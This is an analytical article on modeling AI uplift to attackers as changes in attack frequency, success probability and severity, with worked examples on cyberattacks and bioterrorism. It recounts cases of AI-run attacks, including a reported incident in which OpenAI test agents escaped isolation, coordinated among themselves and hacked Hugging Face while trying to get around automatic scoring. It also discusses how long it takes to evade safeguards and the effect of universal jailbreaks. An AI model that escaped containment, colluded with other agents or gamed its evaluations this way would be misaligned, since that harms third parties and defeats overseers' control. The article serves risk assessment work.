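# Modeling AI uplift as a change in attack frequency or attack severity

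## The risk curve and the three places where AI can change it

AI uplift is the difference that help from an AI system makes to an attacker. A fraudster may write convincing messages in more languages, and a group without a programmer may no longer need one. Assessments of AI misuse apply the term mostly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they mostly measure capability, such as a model's score on a test. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk, since it isn't measured in units of harm or likelihood. Regulators and insurers want to know how much extra harm to expect in a year and how much likelier a disaster has become. Estimating this requires a risk model, and whoever builds it has to decide whether the AI leads to more attacks, lets more of them succeed,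 or makes the successful ones worse. These changes can add the same average harm but change the probability of a catastrophe by very different amounts.

### From a list of scenarios to a curve

Most quantitative risk models go back to a definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, with nuclear reactors and similar hazards in mind. In their definition, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gives a triplet of description, likelihood and damage, and the risk is the set of all these triplets.

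To turn the set into a picture, sort the scenarios by harm and add up their likelihoods starting from the worst. Take an invented country with ten harmful cyberattacks a year, each of which costs at least $1 million:

| Harm of the event | Events per year in this band | Events per year at least this harmful |
|---|---|---|
| $1m to $4m | 8.75 | 10 |
| $4m to $25m | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| $25m to $100m | 0.07 | 0.08 |
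| $100m or more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Plotting the last column against the lower edge of each band gives a staircase that falls to the right. As the bands get narrower, the staircase approaches a smooth curve. This is the risk curve, or exceedance curve, written λ(x), which gives the annual frequency of events that cause harm of at least x.

Kaplan and Garrick insisted on the curve because they thought the popular formula "probability times consequence" was misleading. It equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance whenever the two products match. They preferred "probability and consequence". A curve also shows when two risks have no obvious order. If one curve is above another at every level of harm, it represents the worse risk, but if they cross, someone has to decide how much large events matter relative to small ones.

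### The formula

Suppose attackers make an average of N attempts a year, and the attempts arrive at random as a Poisson process, so one attempt does not change the chance of another. Each attempt succeeds in causing harm with probability p. A successful attack causes harm of at least x with probability S(x), the severity distribution. Suppose also that N, p and S(x) do not influence one another, which is a convenient but often false assumption.

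An attempt adds to the curve at x only if it succeeds and the harm then reaches x, which happens with probability p·S(x). With N attempts a year, the annual frequency is therefore

λ(x) = N · p · S(x)

Randomly filtering the events of a Poisson process in this way leaves another Poisson process with a lower rate, λ(x). If the year is divided into n short slices, the chance of a qualifying event in any one slice is about λ(x)/n, so the chance that the whole year passes without one is about (1 − λ(x)/n)^n. As n grows, this tends to exp(−λ(x)). The chance of at least one qualifying event in a year is therefore 1 − exp(−λ(x)).

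The invented country has N = 200 attempts, p = 5%, and S(x) = x^(−1.5) for x in millions of dollars, from $1 million up. At $25 million the severity term is 1/125, so λ = 200 × 0.05 / 125 = 0.08 events a year, as in the table. The yearly chance of at least one event of that size or larger is 7.7%. At $100 million it is just under 1%.

For rare events, frequency and probability are nearly equal, and people often use them interchangeably. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for expressing cyber risk in money, treats a frequency of once in 20 years as a 5% chance in the next 12 months. The exact figure is 4.9%, so the error is negligible. The substitution fails for more frequent events. In the example, events of $4 million or more occur 1.25 times a year, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. The chance of at least one such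 event in a year is 71%.

Single-event losses can also be confused with yearly totals. Insurers keep a separate curve for each, as *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) explains. Occurrence exceedance probability is the chance that the largest event of the year exceeds a given loss, while aggregate exceedance probability is the chance that the sum of all the year's events does. Ten attacks of $3 million each, for example, produce a yearly total of $30 million but a largest event of only $3 million. The expression 1 − exp(−λ(x)) gives the occurrence exceedance probability.

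### Reading the curve

Harms and frequencies both range over several powers of ten, so analysts usually plot the curve on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Doubling a frequency moves a point up by the same distance whether the frequency started at 10 a year or 0.01 a year.

On these axes, the example's curve is flat at 10 events a year up to $1 million, because every event costs at least that much. Above that, it falls in a straight line, and each hundredfold increase in harm cuts the frequency a thousandfold. The steepness of the line is the tail exponent α, the power in S(x) proportional to x^(−α), which is 1.5 here. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α were 1 and everything else stayed the same, events costing $100 million or more would come once in ten years instead of once in a hundred.

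No real risk curve stays straight indefinitely. Kaplan and Garrick describe the typical curve on logarithmic axes as bending downwards between two limits, the probability of any damage at all on the left and the largest possible damage on the right. The largest possible damage from an AI-assisted attack is usually unknown, and a model with a straight tail omits this limit.

Expected annual harm, the average harm per year, is the area under the curve. Each event contributes one dollar of harm at every dollar level up to its severity, so a $3 million event contributes one dollar at each level up to $3 million and nothing above. The average number of events a year that contribute at level x is λ(x). Summing the contributions over all levels therefore gives the integral of λ(x) from zero upwards, which equals N times p times mean severity when the three are independent. In the example, the flat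 stretch contributes $10 million and the sloping tail $20 million, for a total of $30 million a year, which matches ten events at a mean of $3 million. The tail's contribution is finite only because α exceeds 1.

This area can be read only from a plot with linear axes. Readers badly misjudge it on a logarithmic plot, which squeezes the wide range of large harms into a narrow strip. In the example, events of $100 million or more happen once a century but still contribute $3 million of the $30 million.

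### Chance and ignorance

An analyst who knew N, p and S(x) exactly still could not say whether the once-a-century attack will come next year. This is aleatory uncertainty, chance variation in when attacks happen and how large they are, and no amount of research on attackers removes it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether p is 5% or 8%, or whether attempts arrive at random. Evidence can reduce it, but until then the analyst should present a family of curves, each weighted by how probable its parameters seem. Touzet and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty dominates in AI, where historical data are scarce and outside researchers often lack access to the models. A reader of a published estimate should check which kind of uncertainty its error bars describe. For example, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues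 (2025) simulate only their experts' uncertainty about the parameters. The spread in their results shows how unsure the experts are about average harm, not how bad an unlucky year could be, and they acknowledge that the method probably understates risk when the tail is heavy.

### What counts as one event

Separating frequency from severity requires a definition of an event. Suppose a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, strikes every ten years and costs 10,000 firms $50,000 each. Counting campaigns gives one $500 million event with a frequency of 0.1 a year, while counting victims gives an average of 1,000 events a year of $50,000 each. Expected annual harm is $50 million either way, but the risk curves are very different. When victims are counted, no event reaches $1 million, so the $500 million loss doesn't appear in the tail.

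If AI assistance doubles the number of firms the worm reaches, an analyst who counts each campaign as one event will report a change in severity, because the frequency stays at 0.1 a year while the harm per event rises to $1 billion. An analyst who counts each victim as an event will report a change in frequency, because the harm per event stays at $50,000 while the number of events doubles to 2,000 a year. The two could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every fact of the case.

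The victim rule also violates the Poisson formula's assumption that losses occur independently, because the worm's 10,000 losses arrive together. At 1,000 events a year, 1 − exp(−λ) makes some loss almost certain every year, although nine years in ten pass without any worm. The campaign is therefore the better unit for harm to a whole society, although people will sometimes disagree about where one campaign ends and the next begins.

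A single firm can reasonably take a different view. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard for information security, measures risk from the viewpoint of whoever bears the loss, and for one victim the worm is one modest event whichever rule applies. This becomes a problem when a model of national harm uses severities from firms' loss records.

The definition of an attempt needs the same care. If a mailing of 100,000 fraudulent messages deceives 20 people, it can be counted as 100,000 attempts with a success probability of 0.02%, or as one successful attempt with 20 victims. An AI system that writes more persuasive messages raises p if each message is an attempt, but mostly raises S(x) if the whole mailing is one attempt. Analysts must choose a counting rule before they split risk into frequency and severity, and use the same rule with and without AI. Kaplan and Garrick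 add that the categories in a list of scenarios must be mutually exclusive, so that no event enters the sum twice.

### Uplift, its baseline and its three places of entry

Once the event is fixed, uplift can be defined exactly as the change in N, p or S(x) that AI assistance causes, measured against a stated baseline without that assistance. Murray and colleagues use attackers who make little or no use of AI as their baseline. They first estimate each parameter for these attackers, relying on historical rates and case studies, then estimate it again for attackers with a language model of a given ability. They call the added risk marginal risk.

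The baseline deserves as much attention as the uplift. Suppose a new model raises p from 5% to 8% relative to no AI. With 200 attempts a year, 10 events become 16, an increase of 60%. But if attackers already had an older model that brought p to 7%, the new one raises the count from 14 to 16, an increase of 14%. The 60% figure suits a question about AI in general, while the 14% figure suits a decision about releasing this particular model. Historical rates will also become less reliable as a no-AI baseline, because recent years already include some AI-assisted attacks.

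Uplift can enter the formula at three places.

AI can raise the attempt rate N, either because more people try or because the same people try more often. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the attempts per actor separately because AI affects the incentive to attack and the speed of attack in different ways. The FAIR Institute's model includes motive more explicitly, with the probability that a human attacker acts depending on the value, effort and danger he perceives. An AI tool that saves effort can therefore raise N even if it doesn't improve the attacks themselves.

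AI can raise the success probability p by helping an attacker get past a defence or complete a technical step that would otherwise have stopped him. It can also change the severity distribution S(x), so that a successful attack does more damage. Murray and colleagues give the size of a ransom as an example.

Some cases don't fit neatly into any of these. For example, AI might make possible a kind of attack that nobody could mount before. Its baseline frequency is zero, so multiplying it still gives zero. Instead, we can give the new attack its own curve and add it to the old one, because the frequencies of separate scenarios sum at each level of harm.

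The threefold split is much older than AI risk modelling. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), RAND, an American research organisation, measured threat as the annual probability of an attack, vulnerability as the probability of damage given the threat, and consequences as the damage from a successful attack. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, found the literature on terrorism risk organised around the same three terms. Cyber loss models group them a little differently:

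| Symbol | Terrorism models | Cyber loss models |
|---|---|---|
| N | Threat | Threat event frequency |
| p | Vulnerability | Vulnerability (Open Group) or susceptibility (FAIR Institute) |
| N·p | No separate term | Loss event frequency |
| S(x) | Consequence | Loss magnitude |

The match is inexact in places. RAND's threat is a probability, whereas N is a rate, and RAND recommended defining terrorism risk as expected annual consequences, which reduces the curve to the single number that Kaplan and Garrick warned against. The cyber grouping has an advantage for modeling AI uplift because it puts N and p together under frequency, as the risk curve does. Only their product appears in λ(x), so doubling the number of attempts gives exactly the same curve as doubling the success rate. Telling the two changes apart requires evidence about failed attacks.

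## More attempts: multiplying the frequency at every level of harm

Suppose AI assistance increases the number of attempted attacks but doesn't change how likely each one is to succeed or how much harm it does if it succeeds. The attempt rate rises from N to mN. Since λ(x) = N·p·S(x), the new curve is m·λ(x), and the multiplier m is the same for a $1 million event as for a $1 billion one. On logarithmic axes, the curve moves up by log m without changing slope, so the tail exponent α stays the same.

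In the invented country with 200 attempts a year, tripling the attempts has these effects:

| Harm of at least | Events per year, N = 200 | Events per year, N = 600 | Chance of one or more in a year, N = 200 | Chance of one or more in a year, N = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | 1.25 | 3.75 | 71% | 98% |
| $25m | 0.08 | 0.24 | 7.7% | 21% |
| $100m | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Expected annual harm also triples, from $30 million to $90 million. The frequencies triple in every row, but the yearly chance nearly triples only for rare events.

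If the number of attacks triples, large events keep the same share of the total, with one successful attack in a thousand still reaching $100 million. But there are three times as many draws from the same severity distribution, so the loss that the country exceeds once a century on average grows from $100 million to about $208 million. In general, multiplying the frequency by m multiplies this loss by m^(1/α), so the increase is larger when the tail is heavier.

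### Attackers and attempts per attacker

AI can increase the number of attackers by lowering the skill an attack requires, and it can increase the number of attempts per attacker by reducing the labour each attack takes.

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned from its AI model, Claude, for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely impact. Attackers' skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score. In the second half of that period, more attackers of low and medium skill used Claude for live operations inside a victim's network, and the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%.

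None of these figures is a value for m. They cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Someone who would have attacked anyway with older tools adds nothing to N by switching to Claude. The data suggest that skill matters less than it used to among people who already attack with AI, but they don't show how many new people have started.

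In the same sample, 69% of accounts used Claude to develop attack tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. So most of the labour these attackers saved was in preparation, which limits the multiplier. Suppose an attack needs 30 hours of preparation and 10 hours inside the victim's network. If AI cuts the preparation to 3 hours, the attack takes 13 hours instead of 40, and the attacker can make about three times as many attempts. Even if preparation took no time, the attacker could make only four times as many, because the 10 hours inside the network would remain. The attacker may also spend the saved time preparing each attack more carefully, which raises p instead of N.

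### Attacks that run without a person

An AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, can take over those last 10 hours too. The number of attacks an attacker can attempt then depends on how many agents he can afford to run. To double that number, he might only have to pay for twice as much computing, rather than recruit and trust twice as many people.

The best documented criminal case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the actor behind an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The operators built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and let it search for weaknesses, break in and move through the victims' systems. According to Guru and colleagues, people set the strategy and directed the final extraction of data, while the agent did most of the work in between. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

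This shows that attackers can hand over the labour of an attack to AI, but Guru and colleagues don't estimate how many more targets the operators reached than a human team would have. The decisions humans still make also limit the number of attacks. If each operation needs two hours of an operator's attention, one operator can run at most 20 in a 40-hour week, however much computing power they buy.

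In July 2026 an attack took place with even less direction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack lasting several days against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had started the agents as separate runs of a cybersecurity test, with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to be isolated but found a way to exchange messages. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents were on their message board and around 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their original aim was to get around the test's automatic scoring.

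The 700 agents took part without a larger human team. The scale depended on how many copies OpenAI was running, which supports the idea that computing power could replace headcount as the limit on volume. But a criminal would have to rent or steal that computing power and get access to an equally capable model with weakened safeguards.

If we count campaigns, the incident was one attack carried out by many agents, so it would also be wrong to enter it as 700 attempts. Shivam reports that the agents shared tools and credentials and split large problems into smaller tasks, and that one of them issued about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. More agents per campaign may raise p or S(x) and leave N unchanged.

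### Where the constant multiplier fails

The simplest limit arises when all the attempts are against a single target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 99.997% for a hundred. The first tenfold increase in attempts makes a break-in 6.5 times as likely, while the next makes it only about 1.5 times as likely.

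The expected number of successes, n·p, keeps growing in proportion to n, from 0.1 to 1 to 10. Harm keeps growing too only if later successes do new damage. Stealing the same database ten times does little more damage than stealing it once, so more attempts have their full effect only while there are fresh targets. The most valuable targets are few, and attackers probably try many of them already, so additional attempts may go mostly to smaller ones. The curve would then rise more at low levels of harm than at high levels, and its shape would change.

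Attempts can also fail together. A thousand copies of an agent may all rely on the same software flaw, and if the victims have fixed it, all thousand fail. The cases below keep the chance of success for a single attempt at 10% but vary how much the attempts have in common. In the middle case, there is a 40% chance that the shared method works at all, and if it does, each attempt has a 25% chance of success.

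| Attempts | At least one success, independent attempts | At least one success, 40% chance that the method works | At least one success, all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 40% | 10% |

The expected number of successes in each row is the same in all three cases. So if every success counts as an event, λ(x) still rises in proportion to N, but the successes arrive in clusters, like the losses from the worm.

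Criminals who want money face a further limit, because they have to turn access into income. Suppose a ransomware gang has enough negotiators for 50 victims a month. If AI lets it break into 500 networks a month, it cannot extort 450 of them, and it has little reason to keep attacking at that rate unless AI does the negotiating too. This limit hardly affects spies and saboteurs, who don't need to make money from access. A break-in that earns the intruder nothing can still cost the victim a lot to repair.

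Defenders also respond to a rise in attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, doubts that attacks with non-epidemic agents could kill more than 1,000 people a year. One reason is that this would take more than ten large attacks a year, and society would strengthen its defences after the first few. A multiplier estimated from the first months of a new capability may therefore be too high for later years.

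### A full case: lone actors and epidemics

Righetti's main subject is a rarer and much worse event. He models an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His report for GovAI, a research organisation, multiplies six parameters:

- A, the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
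- L, the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- O, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles and avoid arrest
- R, the share who would try in a given year
- E, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- D, the deaths if it does

The result tables label O as the share of people caught or stopped, but Righetti's calculation uses it as the share who get through. The first five parameters together give a frequency, corresponding to N·p, and D is the severity.

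Righetti then asks what would happen if AI became a good laboratory and planning coach. In this hypothetical scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. AI also helps them produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti wants to know how much risk such a result would imply.

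The scenario raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000, an 11-fold increase. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises 7-fold, from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%). Deaths per epidemic stay at 2.5 million. In the model, this kind of uplift therefore raises the curve by a factor of 7 at every level of harm above 10,000 deaths.

To see why 11 becomes 7, we can multiply Righetti's central inputs for each group of people:

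| Group | Capable people, baseline | Capable people, with AI coach | Would try per million per year, baseline | Would try per million per year, with AI coach | Attacks per year, baseline | Attacks per year, with AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| STEM bachelors | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
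| All | 124,000 | 1,132,000 | | | 0.008 | 0.057 |

Almost all of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are more likely to try, partly because they know the option exists and partly because they have a better chance of succeeding. At baseline, they make up 16% of capable people but account for about three quarters of the expected attacks. With the AI coach, they make up under 4% of capable people. This makes the average capable person less likely to try, so expected attacks increase by a smaller factor than the number of capable people.

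Righetti also doubles the readiness of everyone without a PhD, reasoning that more people will try once they know AI makes success more likely. Without that doubling, the same inputs give only a fourfold rise in attacks, and the gap would be wider. When he raises only the laboratory success of people with STEM bachelor's degrees to 10%, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raises only their readiness to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000.

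In this model, AI that saves time can also increase the number of capable people. Righetti assumes that of the people who put in a month of effort, 32% would continue for three months but only 8% for a year. If a tool shortened the work from a year to three months, four times as many of them would continue long enough to finish it.

Righetti leaves O unchanged in the scenario, although AI helps with planning. The few novices who can do the laboratory work without AI are probably unusually able, while those who need AI to do it would be more ordinary. He assumes that this difference in ability roughly cancels the benefit of better plans.

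The 20% chance that an attack takes off includes a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic at all. All attempts share that factor, as in the middle case of the earlier table, so more attempts with known designs could not raise the chance of an epidemic above 40%. This ceiling hardly affects the result at 0.057 attacks a year, but it would matter if attempts became frequent.

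### Why the medians do not multiply

The published figures are inconsistent. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is an expected 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. With the AI coach, the same calculation gives about 26,000, but he reports 14,000.

The 2.5 million is a mean, and the other figures are medians. Righetti draws each parameter at random from its range, multiplies the draws, repeats this 100,000 times and reports the middle result. For D he uses a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths. Its median is about 1 million, but a small chance of very large epidemics pulls the mean up to roughly 2.5 million. The figure of 89,000 capable people is also a median, which is why the central inputs in the table above give a different total.

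Righetti calls the 2,000 "expected deaths", but it is the median of a range of possible expected values, with a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. If that distribution is lognormal too, its mean is around 9,000 deaths a year, which is the expected annual harm after averaging over our uncertainty. The median still rises sevenfold, from 2,000 to 14,000.

### Virus discovery and the reviewers' estimates

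In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps to identify a virus that is likely to spread. The number of people able to attack stays at 981,000, and their willingness to attack doesn't change. Righetti raises E from 20% to 30% and D from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths, and raises the upper bound on D from 10 million to 100 million. The change in E raises the probability of success and the change in D shifts the severity distribution, so the curve moves up a little and stretches far to the right. The yearly probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the median for annual deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000.

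Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The experts' medians compare with Righetti's as follows:

| | Baseline | AI laboratory and planning coach | With virus discovery as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, Righetti | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Capable people, experts | 75,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
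| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
| Deaths per year, experts | 5,000 | 7,000 | 68,000 |

Across all 11 reviewers, the AI coach raised the median probability from 0.1% to 0.6% and annual deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. So they agreed with Righetti about the baseline but expected somewhat less uplift. Three objected to raising readiness, which one called too speculative. Some also thought trained biologists would cause far more harm per attack than people with a bachelor's degree. If they are right, D should fall as novices join in, and the curve would rise less at the top end than at 10,000 deaths.

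The agreement on the medians is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers and reasoning. Their individual ranges were wide, and some did not overlap. In a separate survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters who had not seen his estimates gave about 0.3% at baseline and 2% in the closest comparable scenario. That is also roughly a sevenfold increase, although their estimates included laboratory accidents.

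### Counting the same uplift as attempts or as success

The six parameters can be multiplied in any order, and A times R, without L and O, gives the number of people who try, whether or not they have the ability. With the central inputs, this number doubles from about 2.6 people a year worldwide at baseline to 5.2 with the AI coach, while the number of capable people rises 11-fold. The share of those trying who get as far as an attack rises 3.5 times, from 0.3% to 1.1%. Together, the two increases again give a sevenfold rise in attacks.

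A laboratory trial like the one in the scenario measures L, so its result goes into N if an analyst counts only capable people as attackers, and into p if the analyst counts everyone who tries. The figure of 2.6 also assumes that R applies to people who would fail, whereas Righetti defines it for people who already have the ability. Those who would fail may be less willing to try, or may give up before anyone could record an attempt.

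## A higher chance of success per attempt

AI can also make each attempt more likely to succeed without changing the number of attempts. If the harm from a successful attack doesn't depend on which attempts succeed, S(x) stays the same, and raising p moves the risk curve exactly as raising N does. In the invented country, raising p from 5% to 15% gives the same curve as tripling the attempts, with 30 successful attacks a year.

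However, p can't exceed 1, so raising it can multiply the curve by at most 1/p. When p is 5%, the limit is 20. If all 200 attempts succeeded, expected annual harm would be $600 million, and the loss that the country exceeds once a century would rise from $100 million to about $737 million. Attackers who already succeed more often have less room to improve. The limit is about 12 for those who succeed 8.4% of the time and 1.7 for those who succeed 60% of the time.

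For the same reason, the effect of a gain in percentage points depends on where p starts. A ten-point gain triples the curve if p starts at 5% but raises it by only a fifth if p starts at 50%.

### Failures, arrests and luck

Although the two curves are the same, the number of failed attempts behind them is very different:

| | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
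| Baseline | 200 | 10 | 190 | 19 |
| N tripled | 600 | 30 | 570 | 19 |
| p tripled | 200 | 30 | 170 | 5.7 |

Failed attempts can warn defenders and lead the police to the attacker. Tripling the number of attempts, N, triples these warnings, but tripling the chance of success per attempt, p, triples the damage with slightly fewer warnings than before.

Arrests also make N depend on p. Suppose a failed attempt has a 2% chance of leading to arrest, a successful one has none, and an attacker continues until he is in prison. His expected number of successes is then p / (0.02 × (1 − p)), which is 2.6 at a success rate of 5% and 8.8 at 15%. Tripling p multiplies his expected successes by 3.4 because he also fails less often and so stays free for longer. At high success rates, this extra time accounts for most of the increase, and going from 50% to 90% raises the expected successes from 50 to 450.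 The 1/p limit therefore holds only while N is fixed. The assumption that successful attempts never lead to arrest is doubtful for the largest attacks, which set off the largest investigations.

Doubling the chance of success per attempt, p, also differs from doubling the number of attempts if that number is fixed instead of random. The yearly count of successes has variance Np if the number of attempts is Poisson with average N, but only Np(1 − p) if there are exactly N attempts. Suppose there are exactly two attempts each year, each with a 50% chance of success. Doubling p makes two successes certain, while doubling the attempts to four also gives two successes on average but leaves a 6% chance of none. If the number of attempts were Poisson with the same averages, the chance of none would be 14% either way.

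For rare, large events this hardly matters, because p·S(x) is tiny even when p is large. If all 200 attempts in the invented country succeeded, the yearly chance of at least one event of $100 million or more would be 18.1% under both assumptions.

### When every step must succeed

Most serious attacks take several steps. If an attempt succeeds only when every step does, p is the product of the steps' success rates, each measured among the attempts that got that far. With five steps:

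| Success rates of the five steps | p | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each | 3.1% | |
| 0.6 each | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| 0.75 each | 24% | 7.6 |
| One at 0.05, four at 0.9 | 3.3% | |
| One raised to 0.5, four at 0.9 | 33% | 10 |
| One at 0.05, four raised to 1 | 5.0% | 1.5 |

Modest help with every step compounds into a large increase in p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. But if one step is a bottleneck, nearly all the possible uplift comes from help with that step. Raising the hard step's probability of success from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies p by ten, while perfect help with the other four steps multiplies it by only 1.5. An AI system that scores well on those four steps but can't help with the hard one could therefore add very little risk.

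Each step's success rate has to be measured among the attempts that got that far. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each step and half have a 10% chance. Averaged over all attackers, the chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying that across five steps gives p = 3.1%. The true figure is about 30%, because the people who pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who are likely to pass the rest. A study that tests each step on a new group of people would miss this effect.

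Repeating a step can also remove a bottleneck. A step that works 5% of the time has a 51% chance of working at least once in 14 independent tries. An AI agent that can easily repeat the step gives the attacker nearly the full tenfold increase without being any better at the step, as long as the failures don't raise an alarm or share a cause.

### Alternative routes

When an attack requires every step to succeed, the steps' success probabilities multiply, so doubling one of them doubles p, the attempt's chance of success. Doubling the success rate of one of several alternative routes raises p by less. If an attacker can try two independent routes that each work 30% of the time, p is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If AI doubles the success rate of one route to 60%, p rises to 72%, which is about 1.4 times as high.

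The effect may be smaller still if the attacker can try only one route. Suppose one route works 30% of the time and another works 5% of the time. If AI raises the weaker route's success rate to 25%, a test of that route would show a fivefold improvement, but p wouldn't change because the attacker would still choose the 30% route. AI matters more when it finds a route that nobody had thought of.

Alternative routes also complicate safeguards, since refusing help with one route achieves little if the AI will help with another. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) must address this problem before they can estimate any risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Theirs starts with the claim that an AI assistant could raise a class of risk above a threshold only by helping novices along one pathway.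 They acknowledge that when there are many routes to harm, it is hard to write test requests that represent them all.

### Success as a function of time

The uplift model in that safety case puts the whole effect of AI into p. It concerns novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The model has four inputs:

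- a, the number of attempts per year, which is fixed
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that novices invest before they stop
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice invests time t

The yearly risk is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the success rate averaged over all attempts, so R is expected annual harm. Uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. (The printed formula for the no-assistant case contains the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake.)

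We can model safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice makes Q useful requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, he reaches the same chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days instead of r/Q. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating E(r) by paying skilled testers to get past the safeguards and recording how long they take. An account ban adds the time needed to get a new account.

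In an invented case with 20 attempts a year, a novice working without the assistant has no chance of success in the first four months, a 2% chance after six months, 10% after a year, 14% after 18 months and 20% after three years. The assistant triples the speed of his work, so four months with it equal a year without it and give him a 10% chance. Safeguards then force him to spend a month evading them for every month of assisted work. Four months now include only two months of assisted work, which equal six months without the assistant, so his chance falls to 2%.

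| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, assistant without safeguards | Success, assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0% | 10% | 2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Average | | 0.5% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

With 20 attempts a year, this gives 0.1 successes a year without the assistant, 0.7 with the assistant and no safeguards, and 0.24 with the assistant and safeguards. At $50 million per success, the uplift is $30 million a year without safeguards and $7 million with them. Without safeguards, the assistant triples the speed of work but raises average success sevenfold, because a quarter of novices stop after four months, which is long enough only with the assistant. If evading the safeguards took two months for every month of assisted work, it would cancel the gain in speed and the uplift would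 be zero.

Righetti counts this kind of time saving as more capable people, while Clymer and colleagues count it as a higher success rate.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of their assumptions are false but think all of them can be made conservative. The fixed number of attempts is hard to make conservative. Suppose the safeguarded assistant also attracted newcomers, so that attempts rose from 20 to 40 a year. Successes would then rise from 0.1 to 0.48 a year, an uplift of 0.38. The model gives an uplift of 0.14 if the analyst sets a to 20 and 0.28 if he sets it to 40. Even the more cautious figure is too low, because doubling a also doubles the baseline that the analyst subtracts.

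They also assume that attempts are independent, although a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets any request past the safeguards, would help every novice at once. They therefore simulate a deployment in which such a jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example settings, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because novices still need time to finish their work, so a developer who can respond within a month would be in time. This result depends on news of the jailbreak not attracting more attackers. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The most uncertain is probably p(t), which someone has to estimate or measure.

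### Trials with people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half had access to leading 2025 AI models, and the other half had no AI.

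On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI. The estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. The multiplier for p implied by the 18-point increase also depends on how many novices finish the chain without AI. It would be 2.8 if 10% did and 1.4 if 50% did.

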